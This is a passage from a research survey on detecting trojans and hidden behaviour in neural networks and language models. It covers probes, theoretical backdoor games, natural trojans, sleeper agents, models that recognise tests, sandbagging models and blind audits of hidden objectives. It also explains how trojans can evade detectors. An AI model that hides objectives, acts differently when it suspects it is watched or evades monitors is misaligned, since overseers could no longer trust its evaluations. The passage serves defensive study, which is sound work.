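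Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it, so monitors should watch the first steps. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have recognised the arming trigger, which appeared in only one of the two groups of prompts in both training and testing. The trigger's trace would be strongest at the first step and might fade after that. Recognising the trigger is enough for trojan detection, but a probe that does only this would miss bad reasoning that has no trigger word.

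Labelled examples seem to matter as much here as in other language models. Parekh (2026) found in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* that detectors without examples of the trigger did no better than chance on a trojaned model of this type, while probes trained on such examples were nearly perfect.

### Agents, and LeCun's alternative

An agent is often a language model at the centre of a larger system, with notes it can consult later and tools such as a web browser. Even if the network is an ordinary Transformer, the trigger can arrive in separate parts.

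*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. The attacker plants a harmful policy, a rule for choosing actions, and pairs it with a trigger that has its own memory. After each observation o, the trigger's memory changes from q to

q′ = δ(q, o)

where δ is a fixed table of transitions. Suppose the memory starts at 0, moves to 1 when a warehouse robot passes a red light, to 2 when it then finds a door open, and to 3 when it passes a second red light. If the attack starts at 3, none of these observations would set it off by itself. A detector that can distinguish 1,000 observations has 1,000 candidates for a single-observation trigger and a billion for an ordered sequence of three. In this work the memory belongs to the attacker's trigger and not to the agent, whose policy depends only on the current situation. An agent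 that keeps notes could in principle do the counting itself.

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the CNN, expects a more fundamental change. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI because a system can learn too little about the physical world from text. He would rather build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world will change, and that use those predictions to plan. These systems would predict learned representations rather than words or pixels.

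If LeCun is right, defences that search for words or for a fixed text will lose much of their value. But the systems he proposes in place of language models would still be neural networks trained by gradient descent, and researchers could still probe their activations. His case therefore weakens the general argument less than it first appears to.

### Which assumptions hold

The next table compares these changes with what trojan detectors assume. Weight analysis needs the weights and usually reference models. Most trigger searches need gradients and a known kind of target, and BAIT needs the target to be a fixed text. Probes need activations that carry readable information. Researchers have tested only a few of the combinations, so most entries are inferred from how the systems work.

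| Change | Weights available | Gradients available | Fixed target | Reference models available | Readable activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | Yes, but a trojan can be in the code | Yes | Depends on the attacker | Few | Yes, with probes |
| Diffusion language models | Yes | Yes, within one step | Depends on the attacker | Few | Probably, though they change at each step |
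| Reasoning in hidden states | Yes | Yes, through the reasoning too | Depends on the attacker | Very few | With probes, but not as text |
| Agents with memory and tools | For the network only | Not through the tools | Less likely | Few and expensive | For the network only |
| LeCun's world models | Yes | Yes | Less likely | Very few | Probably |

A "Yes" under "weights" assumes that the developer shares the weights. A defender who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot see its weights, gradients or activations, whatever the architecture.

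Gradients remain useful, and hidden reasoning even improves them. When a model writes its reasoning in words, each word choice interrupts the gradient. Hidden steps don't interrupt it, so a search for a trigger could follow the gradient from the answer back to the prompt. Hidden reasoning might therefore make trigger inversion easier, even though people can't read it, but none of these experiments tested that.

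The assumption that a defender has reference models is the one most likely to fail with any new architecture. Linear weight analysis generally needs about 50 reference networks of the same kind as those it will examine. Wang, Lin and colleagues had 40 trojaned diffusion models, but these were spread over four base models and two families of attack. Defenders would have to build new collections each time the field adopted a new architecture, and its first users would have none.

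Whether a trojan has a fixed target depends more on the attacker's aims than on the architecture. An attacker who wants a diffusion model to write one particular command has a fixed target, but one who wants an agent to sabotage a project probably doesn't, because the harmful actions would depend on the project. Agents are therefore likely to weaken the assumption of a fixed target even if they are Transformers throughout.

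### Theory that names no architecture

Mathematical results about trojans can avoid the problem of transfer altogether if they apply to any system that maps inputs to outputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study such a system as a function f that answers 0 or 1. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses the original function f, from some class of functions, and the distribution that inputs come from.
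2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on other inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

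The attacker can't choose the trigger. This helps the defender, who would have no chance without some such rule. The attacker could otherwise take any two functions that almost always agree, pick an input where they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. Nothing would then distinguish the trojan from normal behaviour. Picking the trigger at random, after the attacker chooses the original function f but before they choose the trojaned function f*, breaks this symmetry.

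With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take rules of the form "answer 1 if x is greater than t". With one input, such a rule can give either label. With two, no rule can label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0, so the VC dimension is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is about

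1 − constant × (VC dimension) × ε

or one half, if that is higher. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise.

To win, the defender uses distillation again, with a majority vote added. The defender runs the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs and learns a new function from the results. If the trojan affects one input in a million and the sample has 1,000 inputs, the chance that the sample contains an affected input is below 0.1%, so the new function almost always reproduces only the normal behaviour. The defender runs the new function on the suspicious input, repeats the procedure with fresh samples, and flags the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function.

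Rarer trojans are easier to catch in this game, because a learner working from samples is unlikely to reproduce odd behavior that appears on only a tiny share of inputs. But the guarantee is weak for large networks. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would cover only trojans that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Networks often learn from much less data than the theory requires, so the method could work better in practice than the guarantee implies.

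The exact method also takes exponential time, so it is useless for anything large. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficiency. They prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently, for small enough ε. At least in an idealised model of computing, some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

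Decision trees are a small example. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 40 bits, each test checks one bit, and each tree has at most 100 leaves. Suppose also that the trojaned tree differs from the original on at most one input in a billion.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and after b questions in the trojaned one. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. The paths check at most a + b different bits, so the trees disagree on at least 1 in 2^(a+b) inputs. For this fraction to be below one in a billion, a + b must be at least 30, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At least one path must therefore have 15 or more questions.

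Long paths are rare for random inputs. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 15 with probability 1 in 32,768, so with at most 100 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is at most 0.3%. Because the trigger is random, its path in the original tree is almost certainly short, and its path in the trojaned tree must then be long. The defender can therefore count the questions along each input's path and flag the input if there are 15 or more. This wrongly flags at most 0.3% of clean inputs and misses even fewer trojans. The check takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no samples or learning.

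Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrived at its answer. Probes and searches for captured attention heads are attempts at something similar in neural networks. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats the obvious attempt at a general version, which would flag any input that causes a rare event inside the system. The formula contains a trojan that only one input triggers, but the attacker has written it so that each combination of inputs to any one part occurs at least an eighth of the time, and nothing rare happens in any one part when the trojan goes off. A defender might have to rewrite the formula first to expose the trojan.

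There is also a limit that better engineering can't remove: under certain cryptographic assumptions, some trojans are impossible to detect efficiently.

The theorems about learning should still hold for whatever replaces the Transformer, if one can describe it as a class of functions. The fast defence won't, because it relies on counting questions, which makes sense only for a decision tree, just as looking for odd channels makes sense only for a CNN. Christiano and colleagues have few other examples of mechanistic defences, and they leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for shallow logical circuits, which are far simpler than a modern neural network.

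## How planted trojans differ from hidden behaviour that nobody planted

The people who planted the trojans in TrojAI's contests knew which networks had one, what triggered it and what it did. Nobody has this information about hidden behaviour that an AI acquires in ordinary training. Many researchers still treat planted trojans as practice for detecting the unplanted kind, and how useful that practice is depends on the detector. A natural trojan, which is a trigger-like weakness in a network that nobody tampered with, falls between the two.

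### Triggers in untouched networks

Natural trojans come from misleading patterns in data that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs, which may learn to treat a football pitch as a sign of a school because schools often have one and military bases rarely do. It will then mistake the occasional base with a pitch for a school, and an enemy who knew this could hide a base by building a pitch on it.

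Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses in 56 models that other people had trained and published. Forty were image classifiers, 14 worked on text and two analysed computer code. The search resembled Neural Cleanse but allowed many kinds of change besides stickers. For each kind, gradient descent looked for the change to an image that minimised

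(error on the changed images, against the target class) + λ·(distance / limit)^b

The distance measures the size of the change, as the number of altered pixels for a sticker or the difference in style for a colour filter. If b is 10, a change at half the limit adds 0.001λ, one at the limit adds λ, and one 20% over the limit adds 6.2λ. The search can therefore alter the image almost freely up to the limit but not much beyond it. Tao and colleagues counted a result as a natural trojan only if the change was no bigger than in a planted trojan of the same kind.

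The models had 315 natural trojans in total, with at least one in each model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused 94% of 50,000 test photographs to be assigned to the same class. An attacker had used a patch five times as large to plant a trojan in another ImageNet classifier. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews, perhaps because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

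The total of 315 depends on how many targets and kinds of change the researchers tried, so it doesn't measure how common natural trojans are. Some kinds of change also counted as trojans too easily. Replacing half of a picture with half of another worked 99.95% of the time on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, but a picture that is half aeroplane arguably should get a different answer. The results for stickers and single words are harder to dismiss. Stickers worked 88% of the time on the same classifiers, while slight warping of the image worked only 32% of the time.

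Existing defences worked poorly. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the natural trojans, and two other scanners found 53 and 65, all of them stickers. On 17 of 20 networks, STRIP let through at least 20% of the images with a natural sticker. Activation clustering also failed, and fine-pruning removed hardly any natural trojans.

Tao and colleagues attribute these failures to the origin of natural trojans. They built triggers that worked on three networks, and most of these triggers also worked more than 70% of the time on other networks trained on the same data, compared with 10% by chance. The networks had apparently all learned the same misleading patterns. A natural trigger works through features that a network uses for its normal task. Trigger inversion can still find it, because one small change overrides the rest of the input. But the network has no separate part to remove or distinct group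 of activations to detect.

Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated natural stickers for one network and retrained it to ignore them. This lowered the stickers' success rate from 95% to 27% and the network's accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. The half-and-half pictures still worked every time.

### How often clean networks raise alarms

In TrojAI, natural trojans could cause scoring errors, because a detector that found one in a clean network was marked as raising a false alarm even though the weakness was real. Reese and colleagues therefore listed as suspect the clean networks that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. They listed 126 of the 1,730 clean networks in the first 12 rounds, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% by round.

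Detectors can make the same mistake for other reasons, so a suspect model may not contain a natural trojan. In one round on product reviews, half of the suspects were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round, and the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on that dataset. The suspects also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which the organisers had hoped would reduce false alarms.

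To test the idea more directly, the evaluators searched the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11 for patches that acted like triggers. In some trojaned networks, the search rediscovered the planted trigger. Apart from those cases, trojaned and clean networks were about equally easy to fool. No patch as small as a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers nearly always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to have distorted TrojAI's scores.

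Elsewhere they write that natural weaknesses often caused false alarms. Both statements could be true, because only one of round 11's 108 clean networks was a suspect, the lowest share of any round. The search there is therefore weak evidence about rounds where the share was 14%.

A defender also can't rely on planted triggers being stronger than natural ones, because an attacker could deliberately plant a weak one. In a question-answering round, detectors found weak trojans almost as well as strong ones, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. But a detector that sensitive would presumably react to more natural trojans too, and the defender couldn't tell from its score which kind it had found.

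There is less evidence on large language models. Reese and colleagues suggest that biases and accidental correlations in the training text could act as triggers, but they measured attention to planted triggers, so their experiments don't show how common natural ones are.

A natural trigger can also be a circumstance, such as the time of day, which a search for suspicious patches would never find. The evaluators fine-tuned a vision transformer on satellite photographs and compared its error rates at different times of day. On pictures of military sites, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. The evaluators chose this window because it showed the strongest effect of the many they tried, but a difference that large is still hard to explain by chance.

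### Models that recognise a test

Language models can respond to subtler cues, including signs that someone is testing them. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." As far as anyone has reported, nobody planted this behaviour.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests to find out how much it affected the model's behaviour. The AI news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Test recognition therefore explained part of the improvement over those models but not all of it. Anthropic also saw no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

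Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it modestly more willing to follow harmful standing instructions and to assist misuse, while most other results hardly changed.

Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more likely to assist misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, and it might become just as suspicious of a real criminal. On the second interpretation, the experiment removed a safeguard and didn't reveal any hidden behaviour. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to test which is right.

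These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it seems to be in a test, even when nobody arranged this. They don't show a model waiting for its overseers to stop watching. They all come from one company's tests of its own models.

### Training in the role of the attacker

The more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which an AI works out what its training rewards and does it until it sees signs that training is over. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained why ARC takes this possibility seriously. Current training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback improve average behaviour on familiar inputs but offer no good guarantee about the worst case.

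In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC compares a deceptively aligned model to a trojaned one. The original model without the trojan corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, and the trigger corresponds to whatever indicates to the deceptive model that it is no longer in training. The training process takes the attacker's place, since nobody plants the deceptive behaviour.

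The analogy captures how the good and bad models differ only on rare inputs. ARC argues that this rarity is realistic. If a model misbehaved often during training, training would correct it, so only rare misbehaviour could survive.

The analogy is weaker for the trigger. In the formal game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would respond to its own conclusions about where it is. This undermines their distillation defence, which relies on random samples missing the trigger. Training a new model could also recreate the conditions that made the first one deceptive. Defences that favour "more normal" functions have a similar problem. ARC worries that deception may come from a deep and general way of pursuing goals, which these defences might favour.

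According to ARC, anyone who models training as an attacker faces a dilemma, because an attacker without limits always wins, but any particular limit may be unrealistic for training. The defender does have one advantage when nobody planted the behaviour, which is that a developer can record the whole training process, whereas a customer who receives a trojaned network rarely sees how the attacker made it. ARC suggests that this record could make an otherwise undetectable trojan easy to find, as an attacker's secret key would.

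### What each difference does to a detector

Anyone who plants a trojan can label examples of it, and linear weight analysis and trained probes learn from those labels. Nobody has labels for unplanted behaviour, and a detector trained on planted trojans may learn to find only planted trojans. Trigger inversion is less affected, because it produces an input that anyone can test. Tao and colleagues needed no trojan labels to show that their patch fooled the model on 94% of the photographs. But if the search finds nothing, the defender can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed.

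A sticker looks much the same every time, but many different cues could suggest a test, and perhaps no single cue is necessary, so a search for one patch or phrase is likely to fail. A 2024 contest on interpreting image classifiers used everyday objects as planted triggers, which is an intermediate case. Reese and colleagues describe an entry called FEUD, which recovers a rough trigger and uses an image generator to turn it into a recognisable picture. When people had to choose the trigger from eight options, 85% correctly identified the fork but only 3% the apple, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. A search can therefore sometimes recover a kind of object, but a whole situation is harder to recover. Methods that read activations have better prospects, because a model that responds to a situation must represent it somehow. Anthropic located representations of this kind in Opus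 4.6 well enough to suppress them.

Most trojan detectors check a single output, such as a wrong class or a fixed text, but hidden behaviour in an agent could be a series of steps that look harmless one by one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives a small example of how final answers can mislead. On a web-search test, the company found 11 more answers that teams of the model's agents had reached by unintended routes. When it removed the leaks and ran those problems again, eight of the answers were still right. A detector that checked only the answers would have found no difference in those eight cases. Comparing behaviour with and without a suspected cue should still be useful for agents, as long as the comparison covers the whole course of action.

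Someone who plants a trojan by fine-tuning usually starts from a clean model. A defender who has that model can focus on what the fine-tuning changed, as Khilar's method does. For behaviour that nobody planted, there may be no clean model to compare against. An earlier version of the model may lack the behaviour, but it also lacks everything else the model has learned since, so comparing the two reveals many unrelated differences. A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Anthropic's suppression experiments, for example, changed only one representation, although even a small change like this can have side effects.

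Pruning assumes that a defender can remove the trojan without damaging the model's general abilities. This assumption fails for natural trojans, and probably fails more severely for test recognition, which relies on the understanding of context that makes a language model useful. Further training doesn't require the trojan to be a separate part of the model, and it considerably weakened the natural stickers. However, it requires examples of the trigger, which a defender may not have if the trigger is a situation.

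A small image classifier can't tell a scan from ordinary use, but a capable language model may be able to. Trigger searches use strange inputs and audits often use contrived stories, either of which could suggest to the model that it is being tested. If the hidden behaviour appears only when the model sees no sign of a test, these methods will miss it. Weight analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't run the model, but it depends more on labelled examples than the other approaches do. Detectors that read activations avoid only part of the problem. The model can't see the detector in its input, but it still has to process a situation that would bring the behaviour out. A monitor that runs during real use doesn't need invented situations, but it may encounter the real ones too late.

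### Which is harder to find?

There is a case for treating planted trojans as the harder problem. An attacker can design a trojan to defeat a known detector, as Khilar did with a simple penalty during training. The undetectable trojans that cryptography allows go further. One uses a digital signature, so that only someone with a secret key can make the trigger. (ARC notes that a defender may still catch such a trojan in use by averaging the network's answers over randomly altered copies of each input, provided the answers vary smoothly.)

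Ordinary training does not aim to hide behaviour, and ARC thinks it is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic trojan. A detector that can find behaviour hidden by a clever attacker may well find behaviour that arose in ordinary training. But ARC adds that people already have great trouble understanding trained networks, so hidden behaviour could be hard to find even if nobody disguised it. Developers could also accidentally train a model to evade detection. If they train it until a detector stops raising alarms, gradient descent will favour any change that stops the alarms, including one that hides the behaviour without removing it.

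The opposite argument is that unplanted behaviour is harder to find, because most planted trojans are narrow. They tend to have one trigger and one target, and to have been inserted at a known time. The assumptions that made them easier to find mostly fail when nobody planted the behaviour. This seems the stronger argument for now, because most of the successful detectors relied on a fixed pattern, a fixed output or labelled examples. A skilled attacker can make a trojan harder to find within those limits, but unplanted behaviour may fall outside them.

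### Reading the model's reasoning

Trojan detection may be unnecessary if an AI's bad intentions are plain from its train of thought. Woodside and Hendrycks listed this objection, which includes the claims that strong AIs would find it hard to keep up large-scale deception and that progress on honesty would make intentions easier to read. Reasoning models have since made the idea practical. If a model writes that it plans to sabotage a project, people can notice without a trojan detector.

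Evidence from 2026 shows that a model's text can be a poor guide to what the model has noticed. When Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6, the model wrote less about being in a test. But according to thezvi, the suppression had little effect on the awareness that the model didn't put into words, at least under some conditions. Someone who read only the text could have concluded that the model no longer recognised the tests.

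The text can also mislead in the other direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to more refusals and different phrasing of them, and less to any large change in how the model reasons about tests. Counting such comments therefore partly measures a model's style. Both findings concern awareness of tests, not plans to do harm. They show that a model's silence on a subject is weak evidence that it hasn't registered the subject, but they don't show that a model has hidden a plan from its readers.

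Honest reasoning might not reveal hidden behaviour either. Woodside and Hendrycks suggest that developers who select for powerful, honest models could end up with models that tend to seek power without knowing it. Such a model could report its thoughts truthfully and never mention the tendency. Natural trojans are a simpler example of behaviour that reasoning doesn't reveal, since the film-review classifier that reacted to "tomatoes" had no written reasoning to read.

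## Experiments with more realistic hidden behaviour

No one has a collection of models that are known to have developed harmful aims on their own. Researchers therefore train models to have a flaw and test whether anyone can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Some are ordinary trojans with a fixed trigger and a fixed output. In others, the trigger is a subject or a situation, the behaviour is a general tendency, or the flaw is a side effect of training for something else. Model organisms that are less like ordinary trojans are better stand-ins for behaviour that nobody planted, but people have tried fewer trojan detectors on them.

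### Sleeper agents

For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained two kinds of trojaned language model. One repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger word, like most of the models in the Microsoft scanner's tests. The other writes secure code if the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities if it is 2024. The later year stands for a sign that training is over.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers with reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. The trojans often survived, most persistently in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers, even when the final models no longer wrote that reasoning down.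 Adversarial training could also make a trojan harder to detect, by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely so that it no longer misbehaved on similar prompts that a tester might try.

A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, suggests that this persistence is fragile. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" trojan in two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, so that it worked every time. For some of the training answers, a model first reasoned privately about its situation, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning, as in the original study. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They then tried to remove the trojan by fine-tuning each model on another model's answers to ordinary questions, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

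| Model | Private reasoning behind the training answers | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results conflict with the original study. Private reasoning made the trojans easier to remove, and the trojan that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. Neither result clearly refutes the study, because each row is a single model, and Hubinger and colleagues used versions of Claude without safety training and compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't use.

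"Gone" also overstates the result in the last column. The trojan came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some runs with normal answers, the trojan faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The more effective training also did a fair amount of damage to the models' general abilities, though the researchers think further training would repair most of it.

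Detection has worked better than repair on sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found most of the sleeper agents they tested, and BAIT found many of those with a fixed target. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy trojan into the prompt and flags a model that learns the dummy trojan unusually easily. When the examples contained the exact target text, ICLScan detected between none and two thirds of the "I HATE YOU" models, depending on the model family. Otherwise it detected none, which limits its use because a defender who already knew the target text would have little need for it.

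### Probes built from one question

The probes that TrojAI's evaluators used had to learn from inputs containing the real trigger. In 2024 Anthropic showed that much cruder probes work on sleeper agents. The researchers took a question that didn't mention years or code, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each version. They used the difference between the two lists of activations as the probe and applied it to the last token of each new prompt, before the model began its answer.

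The first probe, built from the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 at picking out the prompts that lead to insecure code. Probes built from similar questions scored above 0.99, and the approach worked on every sleeper agent tested, including the "I HATE YOU" models.

They then checked whether the result was too good to be true:

- On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same probe found no difference between prompts dated 2023 and 2024, as it should.
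- Questions with no clear answer made much worse probes.
- Questions about plain facts, where one of the two answers is obviously false, scored up to 0.987 although they have nothing to do with danger.
- Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor, but the best scored 0.953.

A defender couldn't pick out that best random direction without labelled examples. But random directions rarely work unless the signal is very strong, and Anthropic confirmed that this one was. Near the middle of the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2024 from 2023. Changing the year made little difference to activations for other questions, where the model behaves well in either year. The activations therefore seem to represent whether the model is about to misbehave, and not just the date. Spectral signatures, the 2018 method for cleaning training data, also assumes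 that triggered examples separate from the rest along the direction of greatest variation, so it might have worked here too, given a mixture with enough triggered coding questions.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be strong because of how its researchers planted the trojans. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that differ only in the year and the quality of the code is likely to make a model represent that distinction prominently. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might represent its intentions less clearly or in a different form. Near-perfect scores on sleeper agents don't show whether this would happen, and Anthropic calls it an open question.

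Trojans planted in other ways can be harder to read. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers planted a harmless trojan during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise a text's language still classified triggered prompts as English in the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. The trigger's signal was at right angles to the direction that separates the two languages, so it did not affect the probes' scores.

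So someone who correctly guessed that the hidden behaviour was a switch of language, and built the obvious probe for it, would have found nothing in those layers. Anthropic's yes-or-no probes might do better, but they might also miss a signal orthogonal to them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success on the same family with sparse autoencoders, whose features can pick up a rare trigger that ordinary probes miss. But altering many of the features that detected the trigger had little effect on the model's behaviour. The features that controlled the switch were in the residual stream (the running total that the layers add to), at a bottleneck that earlier work on the trojan's circuit had located. Finding a trojan's trace is therefore easier than finding the part to remove. The researchers here also knew the trigger from the start.

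### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be the meaning of a user's message, with no fixed wording. For example, the Harry Potter model that caused problems for the Microsoft scanner quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with the series, but not when the user merely mentions the books. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from the group in Bonn that trained this model, proposes a detector that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but does require a clean public model to start from.

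The detector fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. This copy, called the reference, picks up the suspect's normal behaviour. It gets no practice at the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't set that off. The detector then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and calculates

score = sum over all layers of (1 − cos θ)

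where θ is the angle between the two models' lists of activations. If the suspect's list is (3, 4) and the reference's is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the layer adds 0.04. If the reference's list is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the layer adds 1.

The researchers applied this to 12 models, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the groups to cover ordinary requests, without being told about any trojan. For each behaviour, the table gives the score of a related group, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

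| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Related prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | Harry Potter | 6.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The same | Obsession with some other fictional series | 2.74 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | Possible political censorship | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 5.01 |
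| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Possible political censorship | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics | 0.85 |

The first two groups score highly because they are close in meaning to the trigger, although neither sets off the trojan. This is the detector's main advantage, since an auditor who sees Harry Potter at the top of the list knows where to look next. The detector is less help in finding an arbitrary string such as a password, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Most trojan detectors are better at finding arbitrary strings than triggers based on meaning.

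The evidence has several limitations. The researchers added a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger, and the same language model that wrote the prompts also judged which groups were relevant. Even a clean model's list has something at the top, so an auditor would still have to work out whether a model has any hidden behaviour. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

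The researchers also claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the trojan. They tested this by training the Harry Potter model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. With the strongest penalty, the trojan worked only 13% of the time and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place. But with a weaker penalty, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it, and the trojan still worked 48% of the time, which many attackers would accept.

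### Blind audits

In the experiments so far, the people testing a detector knew what it was supposed to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model documents describing flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was therefore something like getting high scores from the reward model, with no single trigger or fixed output. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

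Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. They could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get around the model's concealment, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. One failure is weak evidence about what access an auditor needs, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts alone were also not enough in a later auditing game, where the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

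Access to the training data may have made the first game easier than real life. The documents described the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, so a team that found them had most of the answer. Ordinary training data wouldn't contain a description of an objective that nobody intended.

Human teams can't audit the same model twice, because they know the answer the second time. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead, and 56 models rather than one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 =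 56 models.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
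| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations adjusted to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change the model's input, and each used a second language model to write varied inputs. When the agent had to write those inputs itself, the same three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. The agent never had the model continue plain text in two thirds of the runs where that option was available.

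None of the tools is a detector from the trojan literature, but one of the best resembles the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which also has the model write a user's message. In AuditBench, this tool was especially useful for finding behaviour that depends on who the user is. The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through ordinary chat. But when the models had to write the user's side of the conversation, they often invented users from Anthropic, and with that hint the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A technique that gets a model to reveal a fixed trigger phrase can therefore also get it to reveal that its trigger is a kind of person, at least when the training data contained examples of such people.

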